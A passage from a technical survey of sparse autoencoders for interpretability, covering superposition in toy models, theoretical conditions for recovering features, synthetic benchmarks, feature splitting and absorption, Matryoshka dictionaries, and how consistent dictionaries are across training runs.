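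Li and colleagues also trained ten separate denoising autoencoders on CIFAR images, each at one noise level, and compared them with a single diffusion model. At low noise, the separate networks learned to copy their input, which agrees with the unstructured filters that Vincent and colleagues saw at low noise. The diffusion model had better features at every level, particularly at low noise, apparently because it shares its weights across levels. The early finding that noise must be strong enough to prevent copying still holds, but choosing the right level matters less when a model trains at several.

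Denoising is no longer the best way to learn image features for a linear probe. *Deconstructing Denoising Diffusion Models for Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) added noise to a compressed version of each image instead of its pixels, another case in which the location of the noise matters. Its smaller and larger autoencoders reached linear-probe accuracies of 66.6% and 75.0% on ImageNet. Both still trailed contrastive methods, and the gap was wider for the smaller model.

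### What filters and classifier accuracy can show

Filters show which pixels a first-layer latent combines, and the contrast between random patterns and edges is good evidence that training changed the encoder. They don't show the decoder or how often the latent is active, which also depends on its offset. Filters in deeper layers are hard to interpret because their inputs are not pixels.

Edges appear with sparse coding and with input noise in both sigmoid and ReLU autoencoders, so the method cannot be inferred from them. They are therefore weak evidence that noise and sparsity penalties lead to the same code.

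A linear probe tests whether a simple classifier can extract the labels from the code, but it provides little evidence about information that the labels don't require. In Xie and Alanwar's JEPA experiments, masks that improved classification generally made it harder to recover the original pixels from the representation.

A linear probe also cannot show that latents are monosemantic. A linear classifier, like a linear decoder, can undo any invertible linear mixing of the latents, so it can be equally accurate on a code with one feature per latent and on a thoroughly mixed version of that code.

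## Recovering known features from superposition in synthetic data

In synthetic tests of sparse autoencoders, researchers choose the feature directions, add a few together to make each artificial activation, and compare the learned dictionary with the original directions.

### A small network that learns superposition

Elhage and colleagues first had to show that a network would learn to store features in superposition at all. Their toy model is itself a small autoencoder, with a code narrower than its input. The input is a vector $f$ of $n$ feature values, and the code $h$ has only $d$ entries, with $d<n$:

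$$h = Vf, \qquad \hat{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}(V^\top h + b)$$

Column $v_i$ of the matrix $V$ is the model's direction for feature $i$. The code $h$ corresponds to an activation in a language model. In the later experiments, a sparse autoencoder receives vectors like $h$ and must recover the directions in $V$ from them.

Each feature value is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The loss is $\sum_i I_i(f_i-\hat{f}_i)^2$, where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$.

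One experiment used 20 features and five dimensions, with each feature 30% less important than the one before. When all features were always active, the ReLU model represented the five most important features in perpendicular directions and did not represent the other 15. A linear version did the same at every level of sparsity. As the features became sparser, the ReLU model represented more than five. It first put some of the less important features in antipodal pairs, in which two features have exactly opposite directions. When the features were sparser still, it used other arrangements that also included the important features.

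The smallest case, two equally important features in one dimension, shows why sparsity matters. Let each feature be active with probability $p = 1-S$. If the model stores only the first feature, its best output for the second is that feature's average value, which gives an expected loss of $p/3 - p^2/4$. If the model instead stores both as an antipodal pair, with $h = f_1 - f_2$, it outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. Both outputs are correct unless the two features are active together, so the expected loss is $p^2/3$.

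| Each feature active on | Loss when storing one feature | Loss when storing an antipodal pair |
|---|---|---|
| 100% of inputs | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 50% | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 10% | 0.031 | 0.003 |
| 1% | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

The pair has the lower loss when $p$ is below $4/7$, or about 57%. Ignoring a feature adds loss whenever that feature appears, while sharing a dimension adds loss only when both features appear, which is much rarer for sparse features. The ReLU is essential because it sets the negative readout of the absent feature to zero. In trained models, Elhage and colleagues saw abrupt switches between such solutions as they varied sparsity and importance.

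### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

To describe larger arrangements, Elhage and colleagues calculated what share of a dimension each feature has:

$$D_i = \frac{\|v_i\|^2}{\sum_j (\hat{v}_i\cdot v_j)^2}$$

Here $\hat{v}_i$ is $v_i$ scaled to length 1. A feature perpendicular to all others has a share of 1, and a feature the model does not represent has a share of 0. For three directions of length 1 at 120 degrees to each other, each has a share of $1/(1+\tfrac14+\tfrac14) = \tfrac23$.

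*Toy Models of Superposition* describes models trained with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions at many levels of sparsity. The fraction of a dimension that each feature received clustered at a few values, each corresponding to a regular geometric arrangement of features.

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Share per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
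| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Antipodal pairs were common over a wide range of sparsity. A model with 30 dimensions could contain many of these small arrangements in perpendicular subspaces, so features in different arrangements did not interfere. In a pentagon, neighbouring feature vectors have a positive dot product, so one active feature produces a weak positive readout for its neighbours. The models learned a slightly negative offset that removes this readout, and longer vectors to compensate for the offset.

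These regular shapes depend on all features being alike. When Elhage and colleagues made one of the five features in a pentagon more frequent, the other four moved away from it. When they made that feature rare enough, the model dropped it and stored the other four as two antipodal pairs.

Correlations had a stronger effect. The models tended to give perpendicular directions to features that often occur together. If there was too little room, they placed the directions close together, and with even less room they stored only the sum of the two features. One test used three pairs of features, with the two features in each pair always active together. When the features were very sparse, their directions formed a hexagon with paired features side by side. As the features became less sparse, each pair merged into one direction. The activation then no longer contains the difference between the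 two features, so no sparse autoencoder could separate them.

Elhage and colleagues thought there was a good chance that the neat geometry was partly a peculiarity of their toy model. Real features differ in frequency and importance and are often correlated, and they had no general theory for such features.

### Reading back three features from two dimensions

With three feature directions 120 degrees apart and no offset, the model's readout for each feature is that feature's value minus half the sum of the other two, or zero if the result is negative.

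| True values | Before the ReLU | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| (1, 0.4, 0) | (0.8, −0.1, −0.7) | (0.8, 0, 0) |
| (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) | (0.3, 0, −0.3) | (0.3, 0, 0) |

As in the earlier example with red, green and blue, a single active feature is recovered exactly, but two active features of size 1 are each recovered as 0.5. A weaker feature can also disappear when a stronger one is active, as the last two rows show. How much these errors matter depends on sparsity. If each feature is active independently on 5% of inputs, about 5% of the inputs with any active feature have more than one. If each is active on 50% of inputs, that share rises to 57%.

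### Why sparsity can identify the directions

A sparse autoencoder has a harder task than the toy model's decoder because it receives only the activations and must also find the feature directions. Reconstruction error alone can't identify these directions, even in the easiest case.

Suppose exactly one of the three features is active on each input, so that all activations lie on three rays from the origin. An autoencoder whose latents have the three true directions reconstructs every activation exactly. Rotating all the decoder directions by 60 degrees, so that each points midway between two rays, also gives exact reconstruction if the encoder weights are the rotated directions doubled in length. For an activation of length 1 on the first ray, two of the rotated latents have the value 1, and their decoder directions add up to the direction of the ray.

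Both autoencoders have zero error, but the first, which uses the true directions, has one active latent per input, while the second has two. Their L1 penalties are 1 and 2, respectively. Any penalty on active latents therefore favours the true directions.

Activations with few active features occupy only a small part of the space. With one active feature, they lie on rays, and with two, they lie on flat wedges between pairs of rays. The features point along the edges of these shapes, so a dictionary that describes each activation with few latents has to use those directions. When many features are active together, their sums fill the space and the edges are hard to find.

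*Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an interim report from the AI company Conjecture, described the first test of this idea with an L1-trained autoencoder. The researchers drew twice as many random feature directions as there were dimensions and combined a few at a time to make each data point. Some features occurred more often than others, and the features' activity was correlated. To measure recovery, the researchers found each true feature's highest cosine similarity to any latent and averaged these values.

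The autoencoder recovered the true directions almost completely. This slightly surprised the researchers, since good reconstruction did not require it. With as many latents as features, recovery worked for $\lambda$ between about 0.03 and 0.3. With a weaker penalty, reconstruction error was low but recovery was poor, as with the rotated directions above. Dictionaries up to eight times larger than the number of features also recovered nearly all of them, although larger dictionaries needed stronger penalties.

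Conjecture also looked for signs of success that don't require knowing the true features. One was a range of penalties over which the reconstruction error hardly changes. Another was agreement between dictionaries of different sizes, on the reasoning that a dictionary can be wrong in many ways but right in only one. A third was the point at which dead latents begin to appear, which on the synthetic data meant that the dictionary was too large or the penalty too strong. On activations from a small six-layer language model, however, the results differed so much from the synthetic ones that Conjecture called for further experiments before drawing conclusions.

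### When the code is wrong although the directions are right

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, asked when the code equals the true feature values. They analysed an autoencoder that shares weights between its encoder and decoder and has no offsets or L1 penalty. Their first theorem is that if the features in superposition form antipodal pairs or polygons, the true directions minimise the reconstruction error. The code is then $\mathrm{ReLU}(V^\top V f)$, which is the toy model's readout without the offset.

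The code therefore has the errors in the table above, whose last row is one of their examples. In another example, the first feature has its own dimension and the other two form an antipodal pair. The true values are $(0.5, 1.0, 0.8)$ and the recovered values are $(0.5, 0.2, 0)$, so the weakest feature has the largest latent. This reduction has a different cause from the shrinkage under an L1 penalty, since there is no penalty here.

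Cui and colleagues concluded that full recovery is guaranteed only when features are so sparse that two are almost never active together. They proposed a modified loss that gives less weight to dimensions that mix more features, and reported that it made latents more interpretable.

The first theorem can't be correct as stated for polygons, because it allows any number of latents from $n$ upwards. With four latents in two dimensions, a ReLU autoencoder can copy every activation, as described earlier. The three true directions do worse, since they reconstruct the sum of two equal features at only half its length. A further theorem, that the true directions are the unique solution for extremely sparse features, has a similar problem. If four features form two perpendicular antipodal pairs, a ReLU autoencoder with four latents has zero error for any rotation of those directions. The solution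 is unique only if something limits the number of active latents, such as TopK with $k=1$. The examples still correctly show what happens if an autoencoder of this kind has learned the true directions.

The dictionary in both examples is perfect and only the code is wrong, as with the amortisation gap. A method can therefore provably find the directions under conditions where a simple encoder computes the wrong values.

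### Conditions that guarantee the directions

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, proved two results about directions. The first concerns whether the data determine them. It assumes that every activation is a sum of feature directions with non-negative weights, and it has four conditions:

- The number of active features per input stays below a fixed limit.
- When a feature is present, its average strength is not close to zero.
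- The feature directions are nearly perpendicular.
- No two features occur together often. Among the inputs that contain feature $i$, the fraction that also contain feature $j$ must be well below $1/\sqrt{n}$.

Under these conditions, there is a minimal set of features. Any other dictionary that meets them contains the same directions, except that it may split one feature among several latents.

The condition on co-occurrence is strict, with a limit of 1% for 10,000 features. Features for a general concept and a specific case of it violate the condition completely, because every input about golden retrievers is also about dogs. In a synthetic test with 256 features in 48 dimensions, the recovery rate fell sharply as co-occurrence approached the limit of 1 in 16.

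The second result concerns Chen and colleagues' training method, Group Bias Adaptation, which has no sparsity penalty. It sets a target for how often each latent is active and adjusts the latent's offset during training to keep its activity near that target. The method divides the latents into several groups with different targets, so that some suit common features and others suit rare ones.

The proof covers a simplified version with one group and a fixed offset. It states that after a small number of training steps, every feature has at least one latent whose direction is almost identical to its own. Besides the conditions above, it requires random Gaussian feature directions, many latents, and features that don't differ too much in frequency or strength. The target frequency $p$ must also suit the frequency $q$ at which each feature occurs:

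$$q \ll p \ll \min\left(q^{(1+c^2)/2},\; d\,q\right)$$

The constant $c$ depends on how the feature values are distributed. The upper limit exists because a latent that is active much more often than its feature also responds to many other features, which pull its direction away from that feature's. This limit is lower when more features share each dimension. In one synthetic test with 128 features, the predicted range was roughly 0.8% to 3.9%.

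The experiments largely confirmed the range, and recovery broke down when the target was far outside it. With little superposition, some targets outside the range also worked, which the theorem allows because its conditions are sufficient but not necessary. A single group also missed many of the rare features when half of the features occurred less than 30% as often as the others. Several groups with different targets still found a good part of the rare features when they occurred less than 10% as often. But grouping gave no clear advantage when features differed in strength instead of frequency.

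Chen and colleagues also compared the full method with TopK, using 4,096 features in 128 dimensions and three active features per input. Group Bias Adaptation recovered nearly all the features, about as many as TopK. Its advantage was that the number of active latents settled near the true value of three, whereas with TopK someone has to choose $k$. But the groups' upper targets ran from 0.01% to 0.1%, which suited this data because each feature occurred on about 0.07% of inputs. With real activations, nobody knows the right range in advance.

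The proof also requires far more latents than the experiments, which succeeded with only a few per feature. For a target of 1% and three equally strong features per input, it requires about a million per feature. The proof treats latents as if they learned independently, so it requires enough of them for one to start close to each feature by chance. In real training, a latent that has learned a feature removes it from the remaining error, which leaves the other latents to learn other features.

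### Merging features that occur together

The limit on co-occurrence matters because a sparsity penalty can favour a single latent for two features. If two perpendicular features are always active together, each with size 1, two separate latents have an L1 penalty of $1+1=2$. A single latent with a unit-length direction midway between them produces the same sum with a value of $\sqrt{2}$, so its penalty is about 1.41. The reconstruction is perfect in both cases.

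The features need not always occur together for this incentive to exist. With a spare latent, an autoencoder can keep the two separate latents for inputs that contain only one of the features, and add a merged latent for inputs that contain both. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are either 0 or 1, these three latents do so:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\sqrt{2}\,(x_1+x_2-1)\big)$$

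The penalty falls from 2 to 1.41 whenever both features are present and stays the same otherwise, but the first latent no longer activates on some inputs that contain the first feature. When the features' sizes vary independently, the merged latent can no longer reconstruct every combination by itself, so merging also makes the reconstruction less accurate.

Researchers tested whether autoencoders learn such combinations. Their inputs represented objects with one of two colours and one of two shapes. A toy model with two dimensions stored the colours as opposite directions on one axis and the shapes as opposite directions on the other. They trained L1 autoencoders on this model's activations. Most latents learned diagonal directions, each standing for a combination of one colour and one shape. Changing the learning rate and the penalty did not reliably prevent this. Some runs with a weak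 penalty found single features, but other runs with the same settings found combinations and had a lower loss.

Other researchers objected that nothing in the activations alone identifies the original axes as the true features. In the first version of the experiment, colour and shape always had the same strength, so every activation lay on one of two diagonals. The combinations are then the sparser description, with one active latent instead of two. In the second version, the strengths were independent and the activations filled a square, so nearly every activation needs two active latents whether the dictionary follows the axes or the diagonals. If the strengths are uniform between 0 and 1, the average L1 penalty is 1 for the axes and 0.94 for the diagonals, which explains why the autoencoder learned the diagonals.

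Inputs with only a colour or only a shape would provide such a reason, because they lie on the axes. By the same calculation, the axes have the lower average penalty once these inputs make up more than about 22% of the data. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that autoencoders miss features the data clearly define, and better evidence that the L1 penalty favours some features over others when the data don't determine which are correct.

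### Too few active latents

In the L1 examples, merging features lowers the penalty. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, showed that merging can also lower the reconstruction error if the autoencoder is limited to fewer latents than there are active features. They mostly used BatchTopK, which sets L0 directly.

Their smallest test had five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions, with two active on average. Four were uncorrelated with each other, but each had a correlation of 0.4 with the fifth. With L0 at 2, the autoencoder learned all five directions perfectly. When training started from this correct solution with L0 set to 1.8, the autoencoder moved away from it, and the latents for the four features each acquired some of the fifth feature's direction. These latents acquired a negative amount of it when the correlation was $-0.4$ and none when there was no correlation.

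A latent is hard to interpret when it contains a negative component of an unrelated feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a latent for French poetry might contain a negative component of a Harry Potter feature because the two rarely occur together.

A case with two features shows why mixing them in one latent lowers the reconstruction error. Suppose only one latent may be active per input, and two perpendicular features of size 1 occur together on 40% of inputs and separately on 15% each. With the correct dictionary, every input with both features loses one of them, so the average squared error is 0.4. If the second latent instead points midway between the features, inputs with both features, or with only the first, have no error. Inputs with only the second have an error of 0.5, so the average is $0.15\times 0.5 = 0.075$.

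Chanin and Garriga-Alonso proved for a similar two-feature model that the correct dictionary does not minimise the error when the limit is too low. It isn't even a local minimum, which explains why training moved away from it.

A larger test had 50 features in 100 dimensions, with 11 active on average.

- At an L0 of 11, the autoencoder learned the true features.
- At 5, every latent was a mixture. The trained autoencoder had a squared error of 2.73, while one with the true directions and the same L0 had 4.88.
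- At 18, some latents were mixtures, but many were still correct.

An L0 that is too low is thus worse than one that is too high, at least on these data. It is also harder to correct. The autoencoder still learned the right features when L0 started at 20 and was gradually lowered to 11, but many latents remained wrong when L0 started at 2 and was raised to 11.

The comparison of errors undermines the usual ranking of autoencoders by reconstruction error at equal L0. Below the true L0, a dictionary that mixes features would rank above a perfect one. Superposition does not cause this, because the features in these tests were perpendicular. L0 had a similar effect in a variant with the 50 features in 40 dimensions.

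Since the true L0 of a language model is unknown, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect measure, the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder directions. Latents that contain parts of the same features point in more similar directions, and in the synthetic tests the average was lowest at or near the true L0. In autoencoders trained on two small language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the average rose steeply when L0 fell below about 200. Sparse probing, which tests how well a few latents detect a labelled concept, also worked best near 200. Many published autoencoders have an L0 below 100, so they may be too sparse. However, some curves were nearly flat over a wide range, and the measure is better at ruling out very low values than at finding the best one.

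### A larger test with realistic complications

Tests with 5 or 50 features may miss problems that appear only at scale. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, SynthSAEBench, has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with 34 active on average. A few features are common, but most are rare. About two thirds belong to hierarchies, in which a specific feature can be active only if its more general parent is. Specific features with the same parent can't be active together, just as a single animal can't be both a dog and a bird. Features are also weakly correlated across hierarchies.

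The researchers trained five designs with 4,096 latents each, using several random seeds and values of L0 from 15 to 45. None recovered the features perfectly. Matryoshka autoencoders, whose first latents must reconstruct the input without the later ones, matched the true directions best. Their latents also activated on the right inputs most accurately, with an F1 of up to about 0.88, although their reconstructions were poor. JumpReLU and BatchTopK performed about equally well. Raising L0 made latents miss fewer appearances of their features but activate more often when the features were absent.

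For comparison, classifiers trained with the correct labels reached an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. A linear readout could therefore extract the information about these features from the activations.

Matching Pursuit autoencoders had the opposite profile to Matryoshka ones. This design replaces the single pass through an encoder with a step-by-step search:

1. Find the latent whose direction best matches the activation.
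2. Subtract that latent's contribution.
3. Repeat both steps on the remainder until $k$ latents have been chosen.

Matching Pursuit explained the most variance but scored poorly on both measures of feature recovery. To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso kept the number of features fixed and reduced the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256, which increases superposition. As superposition increased, Matching Pursuit explained more variance, even though its match to the true directions and its F1 both fell. The other designs explained less variance.

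They attribute this to the search exploiting accidental overlaps between directions. In a crowded space, some latent will always point partly along the part of the input not yet reconstructed, so choosing it lowers the error even if its feature is absent. This complicates the earlier finding by O'Neill and colleagues that stronger encoders infer the true codes better. A search can help when the dictionary is already correct, but when it is also used to train the dictionary, wrong directions may still reconstruct the input well.

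Stronger correlations between features had a similar but milder effect, raising explained variance and slightly lowering F1. This fits the explanation that autoencoders mix correlated features to reduce reconstruction error.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the problem lies in the autoencoders and their training, because the data follow the assumption that features are directions. Part of the shortfall comes from the set-up, though. An autoencoder with 4,096 latents can't give each of 16,384 features its own latent, and this shortage also contributes to mixing. The researchers chose the shortage deliberately because they expect a language model to have more features than any autoencoder has latents, but the benchmark's standard version can't separate the effect of too few latents from other causes.

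### Assumptions that the synthetic tests share

All of these tests build activations by adding up fixed directions, but researchers have found that language models arrange some concepts in a circle, which no single direction can represent. The tests also leave out any part of an activation that has no sparse description. SynthSAEBench, for example, adds only a constant offset to the sum of its features.

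The feature statistics are also guesses. Nobody knows how many features a language model has, how often they occur or how strongly they are correlated, and the results above depend on all three. Chen and colleagues add that it is difficult to check on real data whether the feature directions are nearly perpendicular. Their condition on co-occurrence is even harder to accept for language, in which general and specific concepts constantly appear together.

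In most of the tests, a random generator produces the activations, and no later layer uses them. The tests can therefore measure whether a latent matches a direction, but not whether a network would use that direction.

Because of these gaps, a method's failure on synthetic data is more informative than its success. A method that can't find features in data made only of features is unlikely to find them in a language model, but success may depend on an assumption that language models violate. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest testing such assumptions by generating synthetic data from rival theories of how networks represent concepts, then checking which data make autoencoders behave during training as they do on a real language model.

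## Sparse autoencoders trained on language model activations

Without known features to compare against, researchers judge a dictionary by the texts that activate its latents and by what happens when its reconstructions replace the language model's own activations. A typical study has five steps:

1. Choose a place in the model. Common choices are the output of an attention block, the output of a block of neurons, and the residual stream, the running total to which every block adds its output.
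2. Run a large amount of text through the model and record one activation for each token.
3. Mix activations from many texts and train an overcomplete sparse autoencoder on them, leaving the language model unchanged.
4. For each latent, read texts that activate it strongly and texts that activate it weakly.
5. Put the reconstructions into the model and measure how much its next-token predictions suffer.

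### Towards Monosemanticity

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues applied this procedure to the one-layer, 512-neuron language model introduced earlier. Of the 4,096 latents in the dictionary they studied most closely, 168 never fired across 100 million examples, and another 292 fired on fewer than one in a million.

In the main comparison, one of the researchers rated how interpretable latents and neurons were, without knowing which was which. The examples covered the full range of activation strengths, because many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic in their strongest examples. The median score was 12 for latents, where the researchers considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The median for neurons was 0, which means that the rater couldn't form a hypothesis about the typical neuron. In a second test, the language model Claude used a description of each latent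 or neuron to guess which next tokens that latent or neuron makes more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, where random guessing gives 50%. The human ratings covered only 162 latents and neurons and came from a single person, but latents also did better in the automated test.

One latent responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent is active. That share rises from 25% when the latent is barely active to 98% when it is strongly active. The neuron with the most similar activity responds to a mixture of non-English languages. But in a random sample, the latent was inactive on five occurrences of the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the"), where a different Arabic latent was active instead.

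Later work has increased the scale by training larger dictionaries or more of them. The dictionaries for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet mentioned earlier have 16 million and 34 million latents. Other researchers train smaller dictionaries for many parts of a model and publish them, as in Gemma Scope for Google's Gemma 2 models. The 2026 collection by He and colleagues covers three places in every layer of two Qwen3 models, with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents per dictionary for the smaller model.

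### Dictionary size and feature splitting

A larger dictionary often divides a general latent into several specific ones, which researchers call feature splitting. In a dictionary of 512 latents, Bricken and colleagues found one for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. They found three in a dictionary of 4,096, including one for single digits within base64 text, and many more in a dictionary of 16,384. One of their dictionaries had over a hundred latents that mainly responded to the word "the" in different contexts.

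Some of these distinctions affect the language model's predictions. In the smallest dictionary, a latent for "the" in mathematical prose makes words such as "denominator" and "remainder" more likely. A larger dictionary has a latent for "the" in machine-learning text, which makes "dataset" and "classifier" more likely. The autoencoder's training did not use the model's predictions, so the difference in predictions is independent evidence for the finer distinction. Bricken and colleagues suggested that a model stores many similar features in nearly the same direction and that a small dictionary summarises them.

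Sparsity also rewards splitting when the general concept matters to the model. Describing a comma as "punctuation" plus "comma" requires two active latents, while a comma latent whose decoder direction includes the punctuation direction needs only one. With enough specific latents, the dictionary may no longer have a latent for punctuation. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Leask and colleagues that in a dictionary twice the size of another, only a third of the latents represented new concepts. The rest represented concepts similar to those in the smaller dictionary, but more sparsely.

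Feature splitting does little harm if the parts are easy to recognise. For example, one Gemma Scope dictionary has one latent for tokens that start with a capital L and another for tokens that start with a lowercase l, and together they cover the letter.

### Why absorption lowers the loss

Absorption is harder to notice, because the general latent survives but has gaps. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, showed how the sparsity penalty causes it. Let $g$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $s$ the direction for the word "short", both of length 1 and perpendicular. The activation is $g+s$ for "short" and $g$ for the other S-words. Now choose a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 and give the two latents these weights:

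| Latent | Encoder weights | Decoder direction | Value on "short" | Value on other S-words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | $g-\delta s$ | $g$ | $1-\delta$ | 1 |
| Specific | $s$ | $s+\delta g$ | 1 | 0 |

The reconstruction of "short" is $(1-\delta)g + s + \delta g = g+s$, which is exact for every $\delta$. The L1 penalty on "short" is $2-\delta$, so it is lowest at $\delta=1$, where the general latent does not activate.

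In this proof, the specific latent's decoder direction grows longer as $\delta$ rises, and lengthening a decoder direction is itself a way to avoid the penalty. But the conclusion also holds if the length is fixed at 1. The specific latent then has the value $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, and the total penalty still falls, from 2 at $\delta=0$ to 1.41 at $\delta=1$. This is the same saving as in the earlier calculation for merged features. Under a TopK rule, full absorption frees one of the $k$ places for another latent.

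Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect with four perpendicular features and four latents. The autoencoder learned all four features perfectly when they occurred independently. When the second feature occurred only with the first, the latent for the first feature stopped firing whenever the second was present.

Absorption can also be partial. When the strength of the general feature varied, the general latent made up for part of the variation. With the specific feature at 1, the general latent was 0.22 when the general feature was at 1.00, 0.12 at 0.90, and 0 at 0.75. Weaker absorption appeared even when the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time.

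### The first-letter experiment

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in Gemma 2 2B using a word's first letter, a general feature whose correct value is known for every word. They gave the model a few examples of words with their first letters, followed by a new word, and recorded the activation at that word. They trained a linear classifier on these activations for each letter, then compared the classifiers with the latents in the Gemma Scope dictionaries.

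In one dictionary for layer 3, a latent seemed to detect words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. But it did not fire on "short", even though the classifier labelled that word correctly and the model could spell it. A latent for the word "short" fired instead. Its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the classifier's direction, about a fifth of the first latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly. It therefore added a similar amount to the activation along the classifier's direction.

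The researchers then tested whether the model used this contribution. They measured the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other letters. Removing the "short" latent lowered this difference far more than removing any other latent. Removing only the part of the latent perpendicular to the classifier's direction had no significant effect. The information about the first letter had therefore passed through the "short" latent.

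They used these steps to count such cases automatically:

1. Find the main latents for a letter. There can be several because of splitting, so keep adding latents as long as each one raises F1 by more than 0.03.
2. Find words that the classifier gets right but on which all of these latents are silent.
3. For each such word, estimate how much removing each other latent would lower the score difference.
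4. Count the word as absorbed if one latent has an effect at least 1.0 larger than any other and its decoder direction has a cosine above 0.025 with the classifier's.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words the classifier gets right. It underestimates absorption because it misses partial absorption and cases where several latents share the role. It also stops working after layer 17, because by then the model has copied the letter to the position where it will answer.

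All the autoencoders tested showed absorption, including L1 and TopK versions for two other language models. The rate was higher in larger dictionaries and at lower L0. Bussmann and colleagues later measured the absorption rate at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using BatchTopK autoencoders with 65,536 latents. At an L0 of 40, the rate was 0.49, and information about each first letter was split across three latents on average.

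At low L0, the main latents missed many words but rarely fired on wrong ones, while at high L0 they did the opposite. F1 was highest at an L0 of roughly 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second, though the results differed between letters. These values are lower than the L0 of about 200 that worked best in the sparse probing tests described above, so the best L0 depends on the concept. None of the dictionaries matched the linear classifiers.

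If a latent used as a detector doesn't activate, the information may still be present, as Lamsiyah and colleagues also stress. For example, a latent could activate only on deceptive text and still miss some kinds of deception.

### Matryoshka dictionaries

Bussmann and colleagues designed Matryoshka autoencoders to remove the incentive for absorption. They arrange the latents in a fixed order and train several reconstructions at once, each using only the first $m$ latents. The loss is the sum of their errors:

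$$L = \sum_{m\in\mathcal{M}} \|x-\hat{x}_{1:m}\|^2, \qquad \mathcal{M} = \{2048,\ 6144,\ 14336,\ 30720,\ 65536\}$$

Suppose the latent for "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 and the one for "short" comes much later. If the general latent doesn't fire on "short", the first reconstruction contains neither feature, and its squared error is 2. If the general latent fires, the error is 1. Absorption now increases the error because the specific latent isn't included in the earlier reconstructions.

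The next table compares the two designs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40.

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |
| Training time | baseline | about 50% longer |

The slightly worse reconstruction hardly affected the language model's predictions at higher L0. Automated interpretability scores were similar for both designs. Matryoshka dictionaries did better at sparse probing. Their results mostly held steady or improved as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, while those of other designs often got worse. They also scored clearly higher on SCR and TPP, but Chanin's later audit found those tests unreliable.

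In a small model trained on children's stories, a dictionary with 300 latents had one for female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". An ordinary dictionary with 1,000 latents had a separate latent for "Lily", and the general one no longer fired on that name. A Matryoshka dictionary with 25,000 latents also had a separate latent for "Lily", but its general latent for female words still fired on the name.

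The small first group of latents may still mix features, as happened in the synthetic tests when there were too few latents. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nothing in the Matryoshka design makes the same useful latents reappear in another training run or at a different L0.

### Agreement between seeds

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK autoencoders on a layer of the small language model Pythia-160M. Both received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. By the strict count described earlier, the two shared 42% of their 32,768 latents. Autoencoders with 131,072 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. With nine seeds, about 35% of one autoencoder's latents had no match in any of the other eight.

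Many of the unmatched latents are interpretable. One, for example, responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. The latent it was paired with in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.1 and responded to something unrelated. A single dictionary therefore misses interpretable features that another run would find. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

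Larger dictionaries and higher $k$ reduced the agreement, and longer training increased it. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* shows that the training method also mattered for GPT-2 dictionaries with 16,384 latents. Gerasimov and colleagues used a looser test than Paulo and Belrose, counting a latent as present in another run if any decoder direction in that run had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the latent's. Gerasimov and colleagues called latents stable if they appeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if they appeared in at most 5%.

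| Training method | L0 | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The L1 dictionary was the most stable but reconstructed the activations least accurately. Stability alone is therefore a poor way to rank methods, as is reconstruction alone.

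The unstable latents contribute little to the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, because they fire less than half as often, but removing them still harmed the reconstruction and the predictions much less. Descriptions of unstable latents also tend to concern surface details. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of them, compared with 11% for stable latents.

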